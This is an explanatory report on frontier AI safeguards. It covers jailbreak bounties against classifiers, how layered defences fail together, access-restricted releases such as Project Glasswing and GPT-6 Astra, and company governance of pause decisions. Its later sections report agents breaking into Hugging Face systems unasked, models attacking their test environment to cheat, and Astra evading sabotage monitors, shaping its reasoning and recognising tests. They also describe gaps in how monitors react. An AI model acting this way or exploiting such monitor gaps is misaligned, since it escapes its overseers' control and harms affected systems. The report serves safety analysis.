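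### Red-team hours and bug bounties

For biology and chemistry, Anthropic looks especially for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across many harmful requests. In the first trial of Constitutional Classifiers, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak, despite rewards of up to $15,000. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

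Anthropic then improved the system. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the new version cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, the company invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in one week. The system held for five days before four participants obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

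The demonstration was easier to attack than a real product in two ways. Participants could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, but a real attacker might learn this only by trying to follow the answer. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the week, whereas in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four later versions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained an answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

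| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in actual use | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Check of the model's internal signals, then a combined check | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

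The saving in computation is clear, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's extra computation at about 1% of what the model itself uses. The gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were only as strong as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as strong as the third, that would happen nearly half the time. Many attempts also come from the same person trying variations on one idea, so the evidence is weaker than the number of attempts suggests.

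No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Dividing three by the number of hours without a universal jailbreak shows that this result is compatible with one for every 580 hours of work. A crowd like the one in the public demonstration would spend that much time in about a day. Developers should therefore compare red-team hours with the total time outsiders are likely to spend, and allow for differences in skill. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the third system either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

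A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Under two attacks that got past the older classifiers, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. Since the loss varied between attacks, attackers may find methods that reduce the model's abilities less. Testers should measure what the model can still do once a jailbreak has worked.

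Experience with Fable 5 shows the limits of testing before release. SC Media reports that a public bounty for breaking its cyber safeguards, with about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, produced no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, on simpler tasks. However, a jailbreak that became known after release prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 1 July 2026 Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Because that figure is for a known technique, it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would block a new one.

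For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable in cybersecurity, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. The classifiers still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

### When layers fail together

Developers use several layers so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a model's refusals miss 10% of attacks and its classifier, tested separately, misses 5%. Multiplying the two suggests that only 0.5% get past both. That is correct only if an attack that beats the refusals is no more likely than any other to beat the classifier. The general rule is

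share that beats both = share that beats the refusals × share of *those* that also beats the classifier

| Of the attacks that beat the refusals, share the classifier misses | Share of all attacks that beat both |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent failures) | 0.5% |
| 25% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5% |

In the last row, every attack that beats the classifier also beats the refusals, so the refusals add no protection. The classifier's separate test result is 5% in all three rows, and only testing the layers together can distinguish the rows.

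Safeguard layers tend to fail together when they were trained on similar examples or examine the same text. Two such layers may both classify a well-disguised request as harmless. Attackers make this worse by keeping the prompts that get past one layer and adjusting them until they get past the next.

OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely. Anthropic combines two kinds of classifier: a separate model that reads the text, and a *probe*, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal signals. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's ratings agreed less with those of a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. The probe and a text classifier together also stopped more attacks than two text classifiers did, although the probe needed almost no computation.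 Both kinds were trained on similar data, so combining different methods seems to help even without different training data.

The order of the layers also matters, because in a two-stage system the second classifier checks only what the first one flags. If the first flags 99% of dangerous exchanges and the second recognises 95% of those, the system catches 94%. The second classifier would catch slightly more alone if it checked every exchange and still recognised 95% of the dangerous ones. The first stage saves money, but it has to be very sensitive. OpenAI runs more than one first-stage classifier on Astra and passes an exchange to the second stage if any of them flags it.

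The most reliable way to find the combined failure rate is to attack the complete system. Four private organisations did this for Astra, and OpenAI told them which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which cover both how much forbidden help an attack obtains and how much ability the model loses. OpenAI's own automated search had more information, including the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and used the equivalent of at least 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. It found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws. OpenAI added protections against them, which it continues to test.

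### Protecting the weights

In the invented example, a stolen model that reached all 200 would-be misusers would add 8 successes a year, however good the product's classifiers were. A 5% annual chance of such a theft would add an expected 0.4 successes a year, which is the whole tolerance. If the developer had set aside 0.1 for theft, the chance would have to be 1.25% or less. The actual limit is lower still, because the thieves would keep the model in later years.

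No test can directly measure a probability that small, so companies aim to withstand particular kinds of attacker. Google uses a scale of security levels from RAND, a US research organisation.

| Google's threshold | Recommended level | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cybersecurity or manipulation | 2+ | Background checks, teams that watch for insider threats, simulated attacks by well-resourced groups |
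| Substantial acceleration of AI research | 3 | Level 2+, with no single person able to gain access alone and stronger controls on outgoing data |
| Full automation of an AI research team | 4 | Level 3, with isolated weights and better-protected data centres |

Google recommends only level 2+ for biological weapons, partly because the people who would gain most from the model probably lack the skill to steal it. But a more capable thief could sell them the weights or publish them. Anthropic recommends that the industry use roughly level 4 for models that could help create *new* chemical or biological weapons.

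OpenAI strengthened its protection of Astra's weights, in part by encrypting the saved versions of the model and tightening access to them. These measures address real ways of stealing a model, but the security section of Astra's system card doesn't name a RAND level or the kind of attacker that OpenAI expects to keep out. If OpenAI published that target and a summary of which simulated thefts failed, outsiders could judge the protection without attackers learning the details of how it works.

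## Choosing between restricted access and monitored release

How widely a developer can safely release a model depends on the safeguards it has ready. A developer whose classifiers still miss too many attacks may be able to trust fifty organisations with the model, but not the public. If only a few attackers would get through, the developer may be able to sell the model to everyone and rely on monitoring to catch them. In practice, developers can choose from six forms of release.

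| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Only the people testing it | Choose any other form |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Monitor, limit or stop any use |
| Vetted organisations | Approved customers | Monitor them and withdraw access |
| General release with some abilities blocked | Anyone, but not for every task | Change what it blocks, or withdraw access |
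| General release with monitoring | Anyone | Stop tasks, close accounts or withdraw access |
| Open weights | Anyone, on their own computers | Nothing about copies people already have |

The two middle forms of general release, blocking some tasks and monitoring use, usually go together, since a developer that blocks tasks also needs to watch for people getting around the blocks. Internal use still carries risk, because a model can take unauthorised actions on the company's own systems. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass a set of behavioural tests before staff could use it as a coding agent, and still limited its use for an initial period. A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer block tasks or monitor use, because anyone can run the model privately and train away its refusals.

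### What decides the choice

Monitoring prevents harm only if the developer can recognise an attack while the attacker still needs the model. That is plausible for a novice trying to make a biological weapon, who would probably need help many times over weeks or months. It is less plausible in cybersecurity, where one working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) may be enough. Closing the account doesn't remove an exploit the attacker has already saved. OpenAI also expects some attackers to spread harmless-looking steps across several sessions, accounts and products, which makes the attack harder to recognise.

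When OpenAI notices a suspicious account, it can add monitoring, make the model refuse more requests, remove the most advanced abilities or ban the user. A business that builds a product on the model can label each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the business's other customers.

A developer also needs to be able to withdraw access selectively, which can be hard. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the company received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, but vetting an organisation doesn't identify the individual people using the model.

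Withdrawing a model also becomes more disruptive as more people use it. Anthropic objected that the order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people. A developer that would hesitate to withdraw its model should rely less on that option when deciding how to release it.

Restricting access to a model sacrifices the least benefit when a few users can produce most of it. For example, the maintainers of a widely used operating system can fix a flaw once and protect everyone who installs the update. If attackers are likely to gain the model's abilities soon, that is a good reason to give those maintainers access first. A head start is less useful in biology, where no equivalent of a software update could protect most people within weeks. Restriction also sacrifices more when the benefits come from millions of people using a model for their own work.

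A restriction achieves little if attackers can buy an equally capable model elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release their models without adequate safeguards. A developer that restricts a model to give defenders a head start therefore needs a plan for when comparable models become available.

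### Claude Mythos Preview: selected organisations first

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with no plans for a general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) reports that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

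Claude Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, explained that Anthropic restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare. The case for restriction was strong because an attacker could do serious damage with a single exploit, a few dozen organisations could fix software that almost everyone uses, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted for a public release.

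Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by the start of June. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic said the new bottleneck was checking, disclosing and patching the flaws, so the number patched would be a better measure of what the restriction achieved than the number found.

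The programme also reached only a small share of those who needed it. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and its 200 or so partners were at most about 0.2% of that number. Their share of the benefit was larger, because Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

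The head start over other developers was shorter than Anthropic's forecast suggests. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, and it could also sometimes complete the 32-step attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.5 had safeguards for High cyber capability, so its release didn't give the public full access to what Anthropic was withholding. Even so, Anthropic could not safely have counted on a head start of half a year.

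On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models at this level of capability. A week later, on 9 June, it ended the restriction by releasing Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months had passed since the company judged no existing safeguards sufficient.

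The safeguards might have improved quickly, because Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. But AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test, and the two statements, a week apart, don't show which result changed the company's mind. If Anthropic had set a written standard in April for ending the restriction, outsiders could have judged whether the safeguards met it.

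### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: one model in two versions

In November 2026 Anthropic kept the arrangement it had introduced in June, releasing one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards, for approved users. Security teams and life-science researchers can apply through separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. This is a considerable change from April, when Anthropic chose the partners itself.

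Fable 5.2 still passes risky requests to weaker models, usually Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. The choice of substitute affects how much capability is withheld. On CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattack tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, while the newer Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards. Sending risky requests to Opus 5.5 without safeguards would therefore have reduced the capability available to users by less than nine points on this test. An older substitute withholds more but also gives worse answers to honest users whose requests the classifiers flag by mistake.

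Outside the risky fields, the public loses very little capability. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The main attraction of releasing two versions is that programmers and financial analysts get nearly everything the model can do without having to prove who they are.

The classifiers affect biologists most. At Fable 5's launch, they diverted most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Anthropic later narrowed them, but *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* acknowledges that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted. Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. These are among the most valuable uses of such a model, and Fable 5's verification programme has to admit researchers quickly to recover them.

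Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Some business customers have agreements that Anthropic will keep none of their data. Anthropic plans a system that would check this data on the customers' own infrastructure, but eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 before that system is ready. Until then, the classifiers can still divert a single risky request from these customers, but Anthropic is less likely to notice a pattern across requests.

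### GPT-6 Astra: general release, with vetted access for defenders

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September 2026 but held back its strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a small group of testers would get them first, and that other defenders would get them later through Daybreak Blue, which gives vetted users looser restrictions on security work.

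OpenAI measured how much the restriction withholds by giving the model legitimate defensive tasks with and without Daybreak Blue. One set of tasks required proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real by using it. Defenders need these exploits to decide which flaws to fix first. Another set covered red-teaming, in which people attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

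| Tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Out of 1,000 such exploit tasks, Astra would complete about 920 for a vetted defender and 24 for an ordinary user. The model's skill is the same in both cases, so nearly all the difference comes from the safeguards. These tests measure help with legitimate work, and OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks separately, so the 2.4% completion rate for ordinary users isn't the chance that an attacker gets an exploit.

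Daybreak Blue lifts only some of Astra's restrictions. With it, Astra completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws, but fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work. OpenAI still monitors vetted users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. These precautions make sense because someone could steal a trusted account. OpenAI also requires individual members to switch on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, and anyone who doesn't gets the ordinary version.

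OpenAI chose general release because it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough, and because it wants its models to be widely available. It warned that the safeguards would at first interfere with more legitimate work than it intended, including some work unrelated to security.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the vetted programme. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. That gives it a reason to serve defenders well, but also a reason to approve customers it should turn away. OpenAI could reduce this conflict by having staff with no sales targets decide who gets access, and by publishing how many applicants they reject.

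### Comparing the options in numbers

In the invented example from the discussion of safeguards, a model without safeguards adds 8 successful attacks a year. The developer will tolerate 0.4 a year, including up to 0.2 from misuse through the product.

Suppose the developer considers a monitored release. Of the people who try to misuse the model, 5% get past the blocks, and monitoring fails to stop 40% of those in time. If all the misusers are equally dangerous, the release adds

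8 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.16 successes a year

Under vetted access, suppose 1% of misusers gain access, by lying about their work or taking over an approved user's account, and then get the model's full help. That adds 8 × 0.01 = 0.08. Vetted access is twice as safe, but the developer loses most of the benefit.

Both options are within the limit of 0.2, so monitored release looks better. The extra 0.08 amounts to one more successful attack every twelve and a half years. The developer should still weigh this added harm against the benefit of wide use, because harm matters even below the limit.

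The comparison depends heavily on who gets past the blocks. People skilled enough to beat them may also know how to make their activity look innocent. If monitoring fails to stop 90% of these people rather than 40%, monitored release adds 0.36, which is still under the total of 0.4 but well over the 0.2 available for misuse.

When a developer releases both a restricted version and a public version of a model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, people could misuse either one. Those who fail the vetting for the restricted version can still attack the public one, so the developer has to add the risks of both versions together.

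| Form of release | Added successes if monitoring misses 40% | Added successes if monitoring misses 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access only | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Monitored release only | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Both versions | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Offering both versions exceeds the misuse limit in both columns, and in the second column it exceeds the entire tolerance. The table somewhat overstates misuse under vetted access, because it assumes that nobody monitors approved users. If monitoring stopped half the misusers who got through vetting, their contribution would fall to 0.04 and the combined total in the first column would be 0.20, just within the limit.

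Vetting must also reject nearly all misusers to justify restricting access. If 2% of misusers got approval, vetted access would add as much harm as the monitored release in the first column. At 5%, it would add 0.4, the entire tolerance. A developer can test the vetting by paying people to apply under false pretences.

The developer should also test the blocks and the monitoring together. Testers who get past the blocks should keep going until they finish a realistic task or the monitoring stops them. The calculation should use the share who finish, which separate tests of the two systems can't measure.

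### Monitoring for unauthorised actions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by adding a second monitoring system to Astra's release, alongside the one for detecting misuse.

This system reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), its actions, and its exchanges with the user. It looks for signs that the model is doing something the user didn't want, such as copying private data or deleting files. If it detects what may be a serious problem, it can pause or end the task.

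The monitoring runs while the agent works, without approving each step beforehand. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor reacts, so an agent can delete a database or send out private files in that time. Checking every action in advance would close this gap but slow down every task. A compromise would be to require advance approval only for irreversible actions.

What happens next depends on how the customer connects to the model.

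| Way of using Astra | What the monitoring can do |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Pause or end the task; the user may be able to review the problem and resume |
| Responses API, with a continuous record of the task | End the task, which the user can't resume |
| Responses API, without a continuous record | Check each request and send an alert, but not connect the requests or pause the task |
| Chat Completions API | Nothing, because OpenAI doesn't apply the system there |

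OpenAI leaves out the last interface because Astra can't reason and use tools there at the same time. That lowers the risk, though a customer's own software might still carry out what the model recommends. The third row is more worrying, since agents can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams, but those teams must act quickly enough.

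Letting users resume a flagged task is also risky, because they may want the work finished and may not understand the warning. People who see many false alarms tend to dismiss the next one without much thought.

The monitor also depends partly on reasoning that Astra can control. When OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about how to write their chain of thought, Astra complied 60.9% of the time for reasoning of about 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

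In tests of a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, monitors given the model's actions caught sabotage much more often than those given only its reasoning. A monitor designed for the test setting and given the full record missed almost no sabotage. A monitor for the public product has to work in millions of different settings, so it probably does worse.

OpenAI trains Astra to respect limits and relies on monitoring as a second layer. To test the training, it recreated some conditions of the Hugging Face incident by giving models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In another test, models could find a message board apparently used by other AI agents. Among the tests where the model found the board, Sol took the unauthorised action being tested for in 52% and Astra in none, although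 Astra tried to communicate with the other agents in 27%.

These are large improvements, but Astra may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. In a separate simulation of ordinary coding work, its reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 8.83% of tasks, against 2.56% for Sol. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in testing doesn't establish that the model is reliable everywhere.

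OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's internal monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, though the figure varies widely. Anthropic's latest misuse classifiers need only about 1%, but the two systems do different jobs. OpenAI's passes suspicious cases to increasingly powerful AI investigators that examine whole tasks. OpenAI calls the cost of monitoring Astra's public use "significant" but doesn't give a number.

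Internally, OpenAI also has people respond to alerts, which it aims to send within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, its safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A response could therefore take an hour. That might be soon enough to interrupt an agent still looking for a flaw, a search that took Astra many hours in OpenAI's own trials, but it is far too slow to stop an agent that is already copying data.

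### When to decide again

New evidence can make a release decision wrong even if the model itself doesn't change. In the invented example, monitored release starts at 0.16 added successes a year, against a limit of 0.2 for misuse. Any of these changes would break the limit:

| What changes | Added successes a year |
|---|---|
| Better elicitation doubles attackers' success with the unprotected model, from 5% to 10% | 0.36 |
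| A new tool helps attackers finish sooner, so monitoring misses 80% of those past the blocks instead of 40% | 0.32 |
| A shared jailbreak lets 20% of misusers past the blocks instead of 5% | 0.64 |
| An incident reveals that 600 people a year are trying, not 200 | 0.48 |

If nothing else changed, a rise from 5% to 6.25% in the share of misusers who get past the blocks would be enough to reach the limit. The developer can work out such figures before release and agree to reconsider the decision if any of them is reached.

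The developer itself can add new tools after release. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously has more chances to do harm than one that stops when the user closes the window. A developer should therefore treat an agent like this as a new release and repeat the tests that depend on tools, running time and monitoring.

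Jailbreaks are harder to judge, because people will find some for every model and most don't matter much. A report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, led to the June order against the model. Anthropic first described the flaws as minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model had also written code to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

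Anthropic nevertheless added a classifier before it restored access, and the classifier caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. If the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, honest users faced those false alarms for a very small gain in safety.

To make such decisions more consistent, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first. Developers could leave a low-scoring jailbreak for a routine update, but should respond to a high-scoring one by tightening access at once and investigating afterwards.

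An incident can reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products against that incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. The check was useful because the agents had been running in a research environment under different controls. Other developers with similar agents had just as much reason to run the same check.

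A developer also needs a regular schedule, since small changes can add up without any single event to prompt a review. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. It also publishes an analysis between reports in two cases:

- It releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.
- It determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) or automated research than any it has analysed. The analysis must then appear within 30 days.

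Both rules are triggered by a new, more dangerous model. Neither requires an extra report when a new jailbreak, tool or elicitation method makes an existing model more dangerous, so the public could wait up to six months for Anthropic's updated assessment. The first rule covers weapons, misalignment and automated research but not cybersecurity, the danger that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic may well act sooner than its rules require, as it did with the Amazon technique. It could close the gap by promising an analysis within 30 days of any finding that changes the risk from a model already in use.

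Reviews should also be able to loosen restrictions. A safeguard that blocks a vaccine researcher delays useful work every day it stays in place, and the case for it weakens if tests show that the model helps attackers less than the developer feared. A developer that hosts its own model can widen access gradually and reverse the change if misuse rises. It can't do this with open weights, so it should publish them only if the model would stay within the limit after the worst plausible change in the table, with no blocks or monitoring.

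## What happens when safeguards are not ready, and who decides

A developer may find that its model has crossed a threshold before the necessary safeguards are ready. Keeping the model from customers removes only part of the danger, because the model could still be stolen or used internally. Further training could also make the model more capable before the safeguards are finished. The developer therefore has to decide separately whether to release the model, whether to use it internally and whether to keep training it.

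Stopping everything is the safest choice in the short run, but it also stops some of the work on safeguards, because engineers need to run the model to find out how it misbehaves and whether their monitors catch it. If a pause doesn't exempt this work, it can last longer because the safeguards take longer to finish.

### Astra, from July to September 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, including some of Astra's training.

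OpenAI already monitored the work it considered riskiest, but it was not monitoring the model that broke out. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had chosen where to apply monitoring based on an estimate of capability that was too low.

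The table sets out what followed and compares it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused some training after the break-in | No, only a review of whether the safeguards were sufficient |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and stopped Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | It required extra safeguards during development, but not the announcement |
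| 18 August | Explained why it was scaling more slowly, with its largest planned training run still on hold | It required safeguards for models expected to reach Critical, but no particular length of delay |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements | It allowed this if the safeguards were good enough |
| 1 September | Judged that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release | Yes, it required both judgements before release |
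| 3 September | Released Astra | No, but it allowed release |

The large run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI was also delaying models it had not yet built. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which kept the pause from delaying the work needed to end it. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it released Astra.

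Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) was partly right to describe the August slowdown as something OpenAI's framework required. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But on 7 August, OpenAI had concluded only that Astra *might* be Critical, and development that met the new controls continued.

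Whether this complied with the framework depends on the word "specified". The halt ends when OpenAI has specified the safeguards, although a separate rule requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development. On a generous reading, OpenAI specified the controls on 7 August, stopped whatever fell short of them and could continue the rest. On a stricter reading, listing the controls wasn't enough, because the list doesn't define how well they have to work.

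OpenAI came closest to publishing a Critical standard on 1 September, when it wrote that its safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These requirements are more specific than "sufficiently minimize", but they contain no numbers, and OpenAI published them in the same post as its finding that it had done enough to release Astra. The framework had said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. A standard would naturally have belonged in that update, but on 18 August OpenAI was still planning the update.

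OpenAI also went beyond the framework by disclosing a preliminary finding about an unreleased model, although the framework calls for publishing results only for major deployments, and by promising to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for each stage: sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

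The sequence is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay of several weeks, but weaker evidence of what it would do in a harder case. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "safeguards sufficient" in 25 days, mostly by strengthening systems it had already built for earlier models. If the engineers had said they needed another year, OpenAI would have been under much more pressure to find the safeguards sufficient.

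### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group reviews evidence about the model's capabilities, then about its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. Under the framework, the group should keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Leadership can reject the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

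The group's objection therefore doesn't block a release by itself. But OpenAI must document the group's decision and its reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary, so a leader who overruled the group would have to expect colleagues to find out. Employees can also report a suspected breach of the framework.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision together. Staff first draft a risk report, and colleagues criticise it. The two decision-makers normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, after they have approved the report.

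As an exception, both the board and the trust must approve the report if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk but goes ahead largely because its model adds little to the danger from other developers' systems. The second approval is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument attractive. But the requirement applies only if the argument played a "major role", and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

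The same officer also receives reports that the company has broken the policy. Anthropic partly offsets this conflict of interest by letting staff report violations to another executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and by also sending complaints about the officer to a board member. At least 200 employees see the complete risk report, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

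Under the February 2025 version of Google's framework, bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council approve the response plan for a model that has reached an alert threshold. The plan can pause release or further development if the available safeguards aren't good enough. The framework lists several councils that might give this approval, so an outsider can't tell which would make the final decision.

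Stelling and colleagues found that most company frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. They scored companies on having a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic got 75%; G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each; and the median company got zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors, who in other industries check the work of the people who approve a product.

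### What outside testers can stop

Outside testers can change a decision by finding something the company missed, but they can't make the decision. OpenAI's framework calls for outside tests of dangerous capabilities only when the company thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible". The company's Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion, which it weighs with the other evidence. A tester who thinks the model is too dangerous can tell OpenAI and, if the contract permits, the public.

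In November 2026, OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on its premises. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Assessors on site can see much more than testers who receive a finished model a few days before launch. Outsiders can judge the assessors' influence by when they may publish a disagreement and whether OpenAI can release the model before then.

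Timing also limits outside review at Anthropic. The company must send a risk report to an outside reviewer only if the report both covers a model past its threshold for automating AI research and omits important information from the public version. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could appear about five weeks after the chief executive approved the decision. Anthropic hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the board sees the report. That would be a considerable improvement, though the reviewers would still have no veto.

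### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The commitment always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the capability thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would also have had to make the case for regulation to the US government.

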